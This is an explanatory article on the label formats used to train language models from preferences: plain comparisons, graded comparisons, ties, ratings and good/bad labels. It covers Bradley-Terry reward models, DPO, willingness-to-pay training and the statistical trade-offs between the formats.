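# Preference strength, ratings, ties and thumbs-up labels as alternatives to plain comparisons in training language models

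## What a plain comparison records and what it leaves out

In preference training, developers train a language model to give responses that people judge to be better. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Between the two, there is usually a shorter round of imitation, in which the model learns the question-and-answer format from example responses. Preference training uses labels from raters, who may be paid contractors, users of the product or, increasingly, other AI models.

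In a plain comparison, the standard format, the rater sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better response. This records which response won, but not how much better it was or whether the rater chose almost at random. A useless response can also win because the other one was worse.

A rater can give a richer label than a plain comparison by saying how much better the winner is, calling a tie, scoring a response by itself, or marking it good or bad. Whether any of these is worth the extra effort depends on how much a developer can already learn from plain comparisons. Developers can learn a fair amount from them by relying heavily on one statistical assumption.

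### From judgments to a training signal

The classic way to train a language model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the recipe to OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate about 10,000 example responses, then trained a second model on comparisons covering 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

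For a prompt $x$, the developer samples two responses from the model and asks a rater to choose the one they prefer. The winner is $y_w$ and the loser is $y_l$. The dataset $D$ is a list of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$.

The developer then trains a reward model on $D$. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$, for a response $y$ to the prompt $x$. Nobody gives the reward model a target number to hit. What connects its scores to the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 assumption about how choices arise. For two responses $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt,

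$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance each way, and the chance moves toward certainty as the gap widens. Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

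Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the loss

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to the loss. The contribution drops to 0.13 if the winner scores two points higher than the loser, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores.

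With the reward model in hand, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process would wander into strange text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

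Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, collapsed the last two stages into one. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: the model that exactly maximises the objective above has the form

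$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\big[\ln \pi^*(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \ln Z(x)\big]$, where ln, like log above, is the natural logarithm. Computing $Z(x)$ would be prohibitively expensive. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains, worked out for the model in training, is

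$$h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

and putting $h_\theta$ in the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity $h_\theta$ is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of a response to the reference model's. It acts as an implied reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, more strongly for pairs that the implied reward currently puts in the wrong order. DPO uses the same triples and the same Bradley-Terry assumption as before, so it also misses whatever plain comparisons fail to capture.

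### How choices turn into sizes

A plain comparison is ordinal, so it gives only the order of the responses. Reinforcement learning and DPO also use the size of the reward, which is cardinal. The information about size comes from how often raters agree.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if $A$ beats $B$ with probability $p$, the reward gap between them is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. When $A$ wins 90% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. At 60% it is about 0.4, and at 50% it is zero.

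These sizes strongly affect the finished model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the relation for an ideal DPO model. Relative to the reference model, the odds of producing the winner rather than the loser rise by a factor of $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability that the winner is preferred. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value the paper used in a summarisation experiment, a 60% preference multiplies the odds by about 58, and a 90% preference multiplies them by about 3.5 billion. Real training runs may fall far short of that optimum, but a stronger preference still pushes the odds further, so training on the wrong preference strength pushes them by the wrong amount.

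Most datasets hold only one judgment per pair, and a triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response has no field for a win rate. Taken alone, a single label implies a win rate of 100%, which corresponds to an infinite gap between the two scores. The loss for that pair therefore keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's.

The gap stays finite because the reward model generalises across pairs. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs that differ mainly in whether the response includes a worked example, and the response with the example wins 700 times. Raters judged each pair only once, but a reward model that cannot memorise each pair does best by giving worked examples a bonus of about $\ln(700/300) = 0.85$. The model estimates the gap between two particular responses from how often similar responses won in other pairs. A reward model that memorises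 its pairs instead treats every win as if the preferred response would always win. This is one reason to avoid overfitting, and Lambert gives a single pass over the data as the usual precaution.

A reward model can make up for what one comparison leaves out only if other comparisons supply the missing information. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn crude preferences about format or refusal and miss subtle matters of truthfulness.

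Large reward gaps are hard to measure even with good coverage. At a gap of 5, the weaker response should win about once in 150 comparisons. At a gap of 10, it should win about once in 22,000. A few hundred comparisons in which the weaker response never wins can't separate the two cases. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) states that, in general, the number of comparisons needed to fit Bradley-Terry rewards grows exponentially with the largest reward. The paper therefore judges a reward model by how well it predicts win rates, a more realistic target for comparison data. However, a small error in win rates does not guarantee that the responses chosen by the reward model are close to the best in true reward.

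The estimates also depend on what one assumes about careless raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. Under that assumption, a 90% observed win rate corresponds to a true preference of about 94%, and the gap is 2.8 instead of 2.2. At a 60% win rate, the gap is 0.45 instead of 0.41. The same labels can therefore give noticeably different strengths when win rates are high, depending on the error rate the developer chooses.

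### Agreement and importance

The Bradley-Terry model treats how consistently raters prefer one response as a measure of how much better that response is. But raters can agree almost unanimously about a difference that hardly matters, so even a perfect estimate of the win rate can overstate the difference.

Suppose raters compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical except that one has a typo. Raters who notice the typo will nearly all choose the clean version, say 99% of the time, which gives a log-odds gap of 4.6. In the second pair, one response gives a safe dose of a common drug and the other gives a dangerous one. If all the raters know the right dose, they also choose correctly 99% of the time, and the gap is again 4.6. If some of them don't know it and only 80% choose correctly, the gap falls to 1.4. The typo then produces a gap about three times as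 large as the dangerous dose does, even though it matters far less.

The reward gap measures how reliably raters can tell which response is better, in units of their own inconsistency. It often tracks the importance of the difference reasonably well, because big differences in quality tend to be easier to see than small ones, and Lambert's verdict that the Bradley-Terry form is a useful approximation that often works well seems fair. The gap is a poor guide to importance when a serious flaw is hard to spot, such as a factual error that only an expert would catch, or when a trivial flaw is easy to spot, such as a stray comma.

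Middling win rates are ambiguous too. A 60% result could mean that everyone finds the two responses nearly equal, or that 60% of raters strongly prefer one and 40% strongly prefer the other. Both cases produce a gap of 0.4, though a developer would want to respond to them quite differently. Preference strength, meaning how much a rater prefers one response over the other, would distinguish them. There is a formal proof that comparisons alone cannot settle some of the trade-offs that follow.

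### The missing zero point

Differences are all that the Bradley-Terry loss ever sees, so the overall level of the rewards is arbitrary. Add any constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt and the predicted choices stay the same:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,A) + c(x)] - [r(x,B) + c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Rewards of 3 and 1 fit a set of comparisons exactly as well as rewards of −97 and −99, which are the same rewards with 100 subtracted from each. This constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and no number of plain comparisons can determine it. Two excellent answers and two terrible ones can therefore produce identical data. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative.

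Developers commonly shift the scores so that their average is zero. This convention makes training smoother but adds no information about whether any response is good.

This matters less for training than it might seem. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by a per-prompt constant lead to the same optimal model under the drift-penalised objective. DPO depends on this freedom, because the term $\beta \ln Z(x)$ that drops out of its derivation is such a constant. Within a single prompt, training only needs to establish which responses the model should favour and by how much.

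The missing zero point matters when someone uses a score by itself. A developer might want to discard training examples below a quality threshold, resample when a system's best attempt is still poor, or compare scores from different prompts. A Bradley-Terry reward supports none of these uses without further evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that developers should test a reward model on held-out comparisons, on its calibration and on the behaviour it produces, and should not read its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

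One way to record the absolute quality that plain comparisons leave out is to let raters reject all the responses. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds this choice as an "outside option" and sets its reward at zero. The reward of a response then equals the log-odds that raters would choose it over rejection. If they would choose it 80% of the time, its reward is about 1.4. A positive reward now means that the response is acceptable, in that raters would choose it over rejection more than half the time. The mathematics hardly changes, but raters now judge whether a response is good enough as well as which response is better.

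### Why comparisons became the default

The field settled on plain comparisons mainly because of experiments in 2017, which used Atari games and simulated robots, not language models. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and answered each query in three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks.

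That claim about human consistency was a report of experience, and their experiment did not use human raters. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and trained the reward model either on comparisons or directly on the true totals. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. They attributed this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes them hard for a network to fit. On Atari, where they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. These results support comparisons as a fitting target, but they provide no evidence about how consistent human raters are, because the program never errs.

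It is plausible that raters are more consistent when they compare texts than when they score them. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, to use the example in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and still be sure that it is clearer than another answer. But the early argument for comparisons addressed only consistency, and picking a winner consistently doesn't show how much better the winner is. The 2017 raters could also do more than pick a winner. They could call two clips equally good, which the loss treated as half a win for each, or say that the clips couldn't be compared, which removed the pair from the dataset.

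### Where human judgments remain, and the five formats

As of 2026, human raters supply a smaller part of the training signal than they once did. Lambert describes automatic checks replacing them where a program can verify the result, such as a final math answer, code that must run correctly, or an instruction to begin every sentence with the letter g. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly have an AI model grade responses against a written list of criteria, and AI raters also produce much of the preference data in published recipes. Human judgments remain important for tone, style and other qualities that are hard to test, for difficult cases at the edge of what models can do, and for the ground truth behind evaluations. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although the mix they use is not public. The choice of label format still matters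 with AI raters, because when a model picks the better of two responses, its pick enters the same loss and leaves out the same information as a human's.

Lambert reports that the most common way to gather preferences is a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", yet developers often reduce the answer to which response won before training. Anthropic did this with the eight-point scale in its early assistant work. Training on the grade needs a different loss, such as a margin loss, which requires a larger reward gap when the preference is stronger. Ties and single-response labels also need changes to the training method. Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with versions that assign a probability to a tie, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a language model directly on individual responses marked good or bad.

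| Format | What the rater answers | What the label records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | Which response is better? | The order of two responses | How much better; near-equality; whether either is good |
| Graded comparison | Which is better, and is it slightly or much better? | The order and a rough size of the difference | Whether either is good |
| Comparison with ties allowed | Is A better, is B better, or are they about equal? | The order, or a judgment of near-equality | The size of the difference when there is a winner; whether either is good |
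| Rating | What score does this response deserve, for example from 1 to 5? | A position on a fixed scale, from which one can compute a rough difference between two responses | The order of two responses with the same score |
| Unpaired label | Is this response good or bad? | Which side of the rater's own threshold the response falls on | How good or bad it is; the order of two responses with the same mark |

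## Deciding whether preference strength is worth collecting

Developers have two reasons to ask raters how much better one response is than another. First, a model often can't improve on every prompt at once, and developers can't tell from a ranking of responses which improvement to give up. Second, a label that includes preference strength may carry more information than a plain choice, in which case developers need fewer labels.

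### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue for the first reason with an example of two models and three prompts. On one prompt, the careful model avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units. On the other two, the polished model has better spelling and style, an improvement worth 0.2 units each time. The careful model is worth far more overall, by 100 to 0.4, but a developer who has only the three plain comparisons would choose the polished model because it wins two of them.

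Their theorem generalizes the problem. It assumes that the developer has preferences over whole models and must choose from a feasible set, which contains the models that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the reference model. No algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons, however many, can return the most preferred feasible model for every possible set of preferences and every feasible set.

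The proof needs only two feasible models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt and Model 2 to the second. Two developers can agree on both judgments but prefer different models, because one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their comparison datasets are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

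This worst-case result doesn't show how often the failure happens. If a third feasible model gave the better response to both prompts, both developers would choose it and their priorities wouldn't matter. The theorem therefore matters in practice only to the extent that training forces a choice between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, even though the average loss fell. That fits their account, although the loss on some held-out examples can also rise from ordinary training noise. The limit on drift from the reference model gives a more general reason to expect trade-offs, because a model whose average drift is limited has to move more on some prompts than on others.

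Plain comparisons don't record how much each improvement matters, but developers can sometimes supply that information without asking raters. A developer who knows that medical prompts matter most could give them more weight by hand and keep collecting plain comparisons. This stops working when importance varies within a category, such as when one pair of medical answers differs in the dose and another only in punctuation.

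### What repeated choices can recover

The theorem treats each comparison as a fixed fact about which response is better. Real raters are inconsistent, and Bradley-Terry training relies on that inconsistency to infer how much better one response is than another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) draws on that work to show that if raters see everything relevant and choose with logistic noise of a known scale, their choice probabilities determine the total rewards up to an additive constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour.

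Under that assumption, the two developers in the proof would no longer produce the same win rates, because the one who cares more about the first prompt would choose the better response there more consistently. So plain comparisons can settle trade-offs if raters choose more consistently when a difference matters more to them, and if this relationship is the same on every prompt.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows what happens when the rate varies. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a rater picks response $A$ over response $B$ are

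$$\ell = b + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward difference that the rater would find after full deliberation, $a$ is the attention that the rater gives to the difference, and $b$ is a default pull, such as a habit of choosing the first response or the better formatted one. With no default pull, a 60% win rate could mean a gap of 0.4 at an attention level of 1, or a gap of 4 at an attention level of 0.1. The second case is the worrying one, since it describes a serious flaw that most raters overlook.

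The developer can't distinguish these explanations from win rates alone, however many labels they collect. Xing proves that any rewards and attention levels can reproduce the observed win rates exactly, given the right default pulls. Even with default pulls ruled out, the developer can't tell how large the reward differences are, because any rewards that put each majority winner ahead will fit the data if attention can vary from pair to pair.

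Uneven attention from raters can even make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose the true rewards of responses $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 2, 1 and 0. Raters pick $A$ over $B$ 60% of the time, $A$ over $C$ 60% of the time, and $B$ over $C$ 88% of the time, because the flaw in $C$ is much easier to see next to $B$. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks $B$ above $A$, because $B$'s large margin over $C$ raises its estimated reward enough to outweigh its loss to $A$.

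*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general case in which no set of scores can reproduce the win rates. Bradley-Terry training then finds the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. The learned rewards therefore depend partly on which responses the developer chose to compare.

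Xing measured how far real votes depart from a single score per model, using 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. If such scores fully explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models, such as $A$ against $B$, $B$ against $C$ and $C$ against $A$, would add up to zero. Departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant, but summarising the votes as scores loses only about 0.001 bits of information per comparison after accounting for noise. Xing also points out that pooling votes from many users and prompts can produce these departures even when voters are paying attention.

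The Bradley-Terry model therefore seems to describe these votes quite well. But if raters consistently favour a confident tone, the scores can fit their choices well and still include a bonus for sounding confident.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers about importance directly. The labeler picks the better response and then states the most they would pay to receive it instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay and use it to measure how much people value things that have no market price.

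Training then makes the reward gap match the payment. If $w$ is the stated payment for moving from the worse response $y_l$ to the better response $y_w$, the reward model minimises

$$\sum \big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - w\big)^2$$

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this squared error also penalises a gap that is too large. An improvement worth $5 should produce five times the gap of an improvement worth $1. Whitfill and Slocum's Cardinal DPO (CDPO) replaces $r$ with DPO's implied reward to train the language model directly. They prove that, given accurate payments for every prompt and every pair of responses, this kind of reward training always leads to the most preferred feasible model.

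Five labelers, some undergraduates and some freelancers with labelling experience, made more than 25,000 payment judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The labelers reported that adding a payment took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. That is a small increase if it is right, but the figure is an impression, not a measurement. In one pair with a high payment, 6.34, the losing response to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low payment, 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" and the winner was more formal.

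To check that the payments contained more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum compared the two trained models' implied reward gaps with held-out payments. CDPO's squared error was 55.92% lower than DPO's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only CDPO was trained to predict payments. A model that predicted almost no difference for any pair could also have a lower squared error than one that predicted large differences in the wrong places. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments are evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. But that model assumes logistic noise in the choice between two given responses, and allows the gaps to have any distribution across pairs.

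The experiment closest to the theorem used two models that differed on three prompts, few enough for a labeler to judge each model as a whole. Labelers gave an order and a payment for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Each training method produced a blend of the two models, and Whitfill and Slocum counted the method as correct if its blend gave more weight to the model the labeler preferred. The first two rows below show the results. The remaining rows come from Mistral-7B trained on the full set of human payments.

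| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the model that the labeler prefers, 401 cases | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, in the 48 cases where the methods disagree | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Ranks a held-out pair as the labeler did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
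| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The three-prompt experiment is the best evidence that strength helps with trade-offs, because it tests the prediction against people's choices between whole models. It also shows that the worst case isn't typical. Order alone led to the right model in five cases out of six, and payments changed the choice in about one case in eight. The effect may be exaggerated, though, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

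The results from full training are less convincing. As the theory predicts, CDPO does better on important pairs and worse on matters of style. But both methods rank held-out pairs barely better than chance, and the paper gives no error bars for these results. Changing the strength of the drift penalty changed CDPO's basic accuracy from 65% to 34%, so the choice of settings could easily explain a three-point difference. On tests of knowledge and truthfulness, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

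Whitfill and Slocum also ran a simulation that used a reward model in place of human raters. CDPO was trained on the exact reward difference for each pair, while DPO was trained only on which response won. CDPO improved average reward over the starting model by about 50% more than DPO did, and it had passed DPO's final result by step 2,000 of more than 14,000. Because the simulation assumes that raters report strength without error, its result is closer to an upper limit on the value of collecting strength than a forecast.

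### Whether the payments can bear the weight

The labelers never paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by citing a meta-analysis, which they take to show that stated and real payments are not very different. They also allow for dividing each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation, which removes exaggeration if it is uniform. It doesn't correct the error if labelers exaggerate more on some topics than on others, for example by naming a large sum for medical accuracy because that seems the responsible answer.

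A developer could use real money if people were bidding on a whole model. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The study then picked one assistant at random and set its price independently of the bid, so participants had nothing to gain from bidding above or below what the subscription was worth to them. Such bids measure preferences over models, which the theorem is about, but they don't show which responses made one assistant worth more than another.

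The method also assumes that value is linear in money, so one $100 improvement is worth as much as a hundred $1 improvements. If labelers hesitate to name large sums for a single chatbot answer, the amounts they give will understate the rare, serious differences that motivated the method.

Another problem is that the theorem is about the developer's preferences, but the payments come from five hired people, who may not value a safe answer to someone else's medical question as the developer would. On a small set that several labelers judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. Each training pair had only one labeler, so with so few people, one person's unusual priorities can directly affect the reward.

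A developer can record strength without money. A simple scale of "slightly better" and "much better" can settle some trade-offs. If "much" counts as 3 and "slightly" as 1, the careful model in the three-prompt example wins 3 to 2. If we add two more prompts on which the polished model is slightly better, the careful model loses 3 to 4, although its true advantage is still 100 to 0.8. Coarse grades help most when serious differences are not hugely more important than minor ones, or when minor differences do not heavily outnumber them.

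### How much information a grade adds

The statistical argument for strength doesn't depend on trade-offs. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the reward gap $d$ between two responses, and raters see that gap with logistic noise. Fisher information measures how much one label tells the developer about $d$. If each label carries information $I$, then $n$ labels give an estimate with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. For a label with several possible answers, where answer $k$ has probability $P_k(d)$ and $P_k'(d)$ is the rate at which that probability changes with $d$,

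$$I(d) = \sum_k \frac{P_k'(d)^2}{P_k(d)}$$

For a plain comparison, this reduces to $p(1-p)$, where $p = \sigma(d)$ is the probability that the better response wins. Xing derives the same expression multiplied by $a^2$, where $a$ is the rater's attentiveness, so a rater who is a tenth as attentive supplies a hundredth of the information.

Now the rater has four possible answers. The rater perceives the gap as $d$ plus logistic noise, and reports "A much better" if the perceived gap is above 2, "A slightly better" if it is between 0 and 2, "B slightly better" if it is between −2 and 0, and "B much better" if it is below −2. The probabilities of these answers, in that order, are $\sigma(d-2)$, $\sigma(d)-\sigma(d-2)$, $\sigma(d+2)-\sigma(d)$ and $1-\sigma(d+2)$. Statisticians call this an ordinal regression model, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses the same general approach to train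 reward models on graded labels. I calculated the figures in the following table from these formulas.

| True gap $d$ | Chance that A wins | Information, plain comparison | Information, four-way label | Plain comparisons that one four-way label replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.295 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.290 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.273 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.199 | 4.4 |

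Recording preference strength adds little information on close pairs and a great deal on lopsided ones. When the gap grows from 3 to 4, the chance that $A$ wins rises only from 95% to 98%, while the chance of "A much better" rises from 73% to 88%. With 100 labels on a pair whose true gap is 3, plain comparisons give a standard error of about 0.47 and four-way labels give about 0.22. On an evenly matched pair, the figures are 0.20 and 0.18. Finer scales can't improve much on 0.18, because even a rater who reported the perceived gap as an exact number would supply information of only 0.333 per label, which gives a standard error of about 0.17.

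The calculation assumes that raters use the scale consistently and that the developer knows their cut points. If a rater says "much better" only when the perceived gap is above 4, they will use that label 27% of the time at a true gap of 3. A developer who assumed a cut point of 2 and looked only at that share would estimate the gap as 1. The rater would still pick the better response 95% of the time, so the wrong cut point distorts the estimated size of the gap much more than the order of the responses.

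The extra information also mostly improves the measurement of large gaps between responses, where it helps least in putting them in the right order. Pukdee and colleagues note that an estimate orders two responses correctly whenever its error is smaller than the true gap between them. Moderate errors therefore don't change the order when the gap is large. Mistakes in the order come mainly from close pairs, and on an evenly matched pair a four-way label gives only about a fifth more information than a plain comparison.

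Those gaps are still measured in units of rater noise, so a rater who is certain about a typo may call the clean version "much better" even if the typo matters little. For the labels to help with trade-offs, the instructions have to ask how much the difference matters, and raters have to answer that rather than report how sure they are.

Developers may be able to get some of the statistical benefit without asking annotators for anything beyond their choices. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times add information on questions where preferences are strong, which is where plain comparisons are least informative. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times often correlate with the reward gaps that models learn from plain comparisons alone. When the responses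 being compared are long, though, an annotator's time also depends on how much there is to read.

Some researchers claim a much larger statistical benefit. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate that ranking eight candidate solutions to a problem takes about 24 times as many binary comparisons as direct scores. They assume that neither kind of label contains errors. Under that assumption, comparing each of the 28 possible pairs once would reveal the full order, and 28 comparisons is only 3.5 times as many labels as eight scores. Their scores also came from an AI judge, and people's scores contain noise.

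Whether preference strength is worth collecting often depends on how noisy the labels are. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran various tasks on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that comparisons were less noisy than scores. Comparisons were also typically faster to collect but carried less information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the two methods' errors shrink in the same way as labels accumulate, so whichever method is better at a given noise level stays better as the dataset grows. These results concern scores for single items, but the same trade-off applies to grades of preference strength, which can add information or noise.

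### When grades make the ranking worse

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that throwing the grades away can give a more accurate ranking. In their model, a rater's answer is a whole number from $-K$ to $K$, leaving out zero. The sign shows which item the rater prefers and the size shows how strongly. If the true gap is $\gamma$, the probability of answer $k$ is proportional to

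$$\exp\big(\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma) + \psi(k)\big)$$

The function $\phi$ makes the better item more likely to win as the gap grows. The function $\psi$ controls how often raters use each grade and is the same for $k$ and $-k$.

One paper compares two ways to rank items. The first adds up each item's grades, and the second counts each grade as a single win or loss. Both find the true order with enough data, but counting wins gets there faster. As the number of comparisons grows, its chance of error becomes negligible relative to that of adding grades.

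In the formula, the gap $\gamma$ appears only with the sign of the answer, so it affects who wins but not the grade. This means a rater is as likely to say "much better" about two nearly equal items as about two very different ones. Adding up such grades amounts to giving each vote a random weight. If two raters slightly prefer $A$ and a third prefers $B$ with a grade of 3, the total favours $B$, even though the 3 is unrelated to the size of the gap. How much accuracy this loses depends on how widely the grades vary. In the two four-grade examples that Xu and colleagues simulate, their formulas imply that when the gap is small, adding grades needs about 22% or 28% more comparisons to match the accuracy of counting wins.

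In the ordinal regression model behind the earlier table, grades depend on the gap. Among raters who choose $A$, the share who say "much better" is 24% when the gap is zero and 77% when it is 3. In Xu and colleagues' model, the share is the same at both gaps. They justify this model with basketball scores, film ratings and AI ratings of chatbot answers, where large differences are rarer than small ones. But large grades would also be rare if raters graded perfectly and most pairs were close, so this evidence doesn't show that grades are unrelated to the gap.

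Xu and colleagues' simulations confirm the mathematics, but the simulated data come from the same model that the mathematics assumes. They also tested real data from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. For each pair of popular films, they took the viewers who had rated the two differently and used 70% of them to predict which film each of the remaining 30% would prefer. Counting wins predicted better than adding up rating differences, and the result was highly statistically significant.

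The MovieLens test favours methods that find the majority's favourite, as counting wins does. Adding up rating differences finds the film with the higher average rating. The two methods can pick different films, such as when 60% of viewers slightly prefer one film and 40% strongly prefer the other. A developer who wants to predict the next viewer's choice should count wins, but one who wants to maximise total satisfaction might reasonably choose the film preferred by the 40%, which would be counted as a mistake in the MovieLens test.

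Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, reach the opposite conclusion from a different assumption. They treat a graded label as a number between 0 and 1, so that "slightly better" might be 0.6 and "much better" 0.9, and assume that these numbers average out to the true probability $p$ that raters prefer the response. Under this assumption, graded labels are never worse than binary ones. The basic reason is that a label restricted to 0 and 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, the largest possible for any number between 0 and 1 with average $p$, so intermediate values can only reduce the noise. Their experiments used simulated labels, so they don't show whether human raters meet the assumption.

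The two theorems are compatible, because one assumes that grades are uninformative and the other assumes that they are correct on average. Xu and colleagues also don't show that collecting grades is a mistake. A developer can always discard the grades later and keep only the winner of each comparison. If the grades turn out to be useless, the developer loses only the extra rating time, provided that asking for them doesn't make raters choose less carefully.

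### Is the goal an order or a trade-off?

Whether preference strength is worth collecting depends on how the developer will use the labels. Plain comparisons suit choosing the best of several responses to one prompt, or ranking models on a leaderboard by how often people prefer them, because both tasks need only an order. For these tasks, extra money is better spent on more labels for close pairs than on collecting preference strength.

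Training one model to handle many kinds of prompts usually involves trade-offs. Win counts will still lead to a good choice most of the time, as they did in the three-prompt experiment, if the likely mistakes are about equally serious. When some mistakes are far more serious than others, the developer needs some measure of importance, whether from graded comparisons, stated payments or weights set by hand.

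A small trial can show whether raters can supply preference strength. Several raters grade the same few hundred pairs, and the developer checks whether "much better" becomes more common as more raters agree on the winner. If it doesn't, the grades are probably close to the noise that Xu and colleagues describe. The raters then choose between small bundles of responses, such as one with a serious error and one with three clumsy sentences. If the grades predict those choices better than a count of wins does, they are worth collecting for the full dataset.

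## Asking how much better one response is

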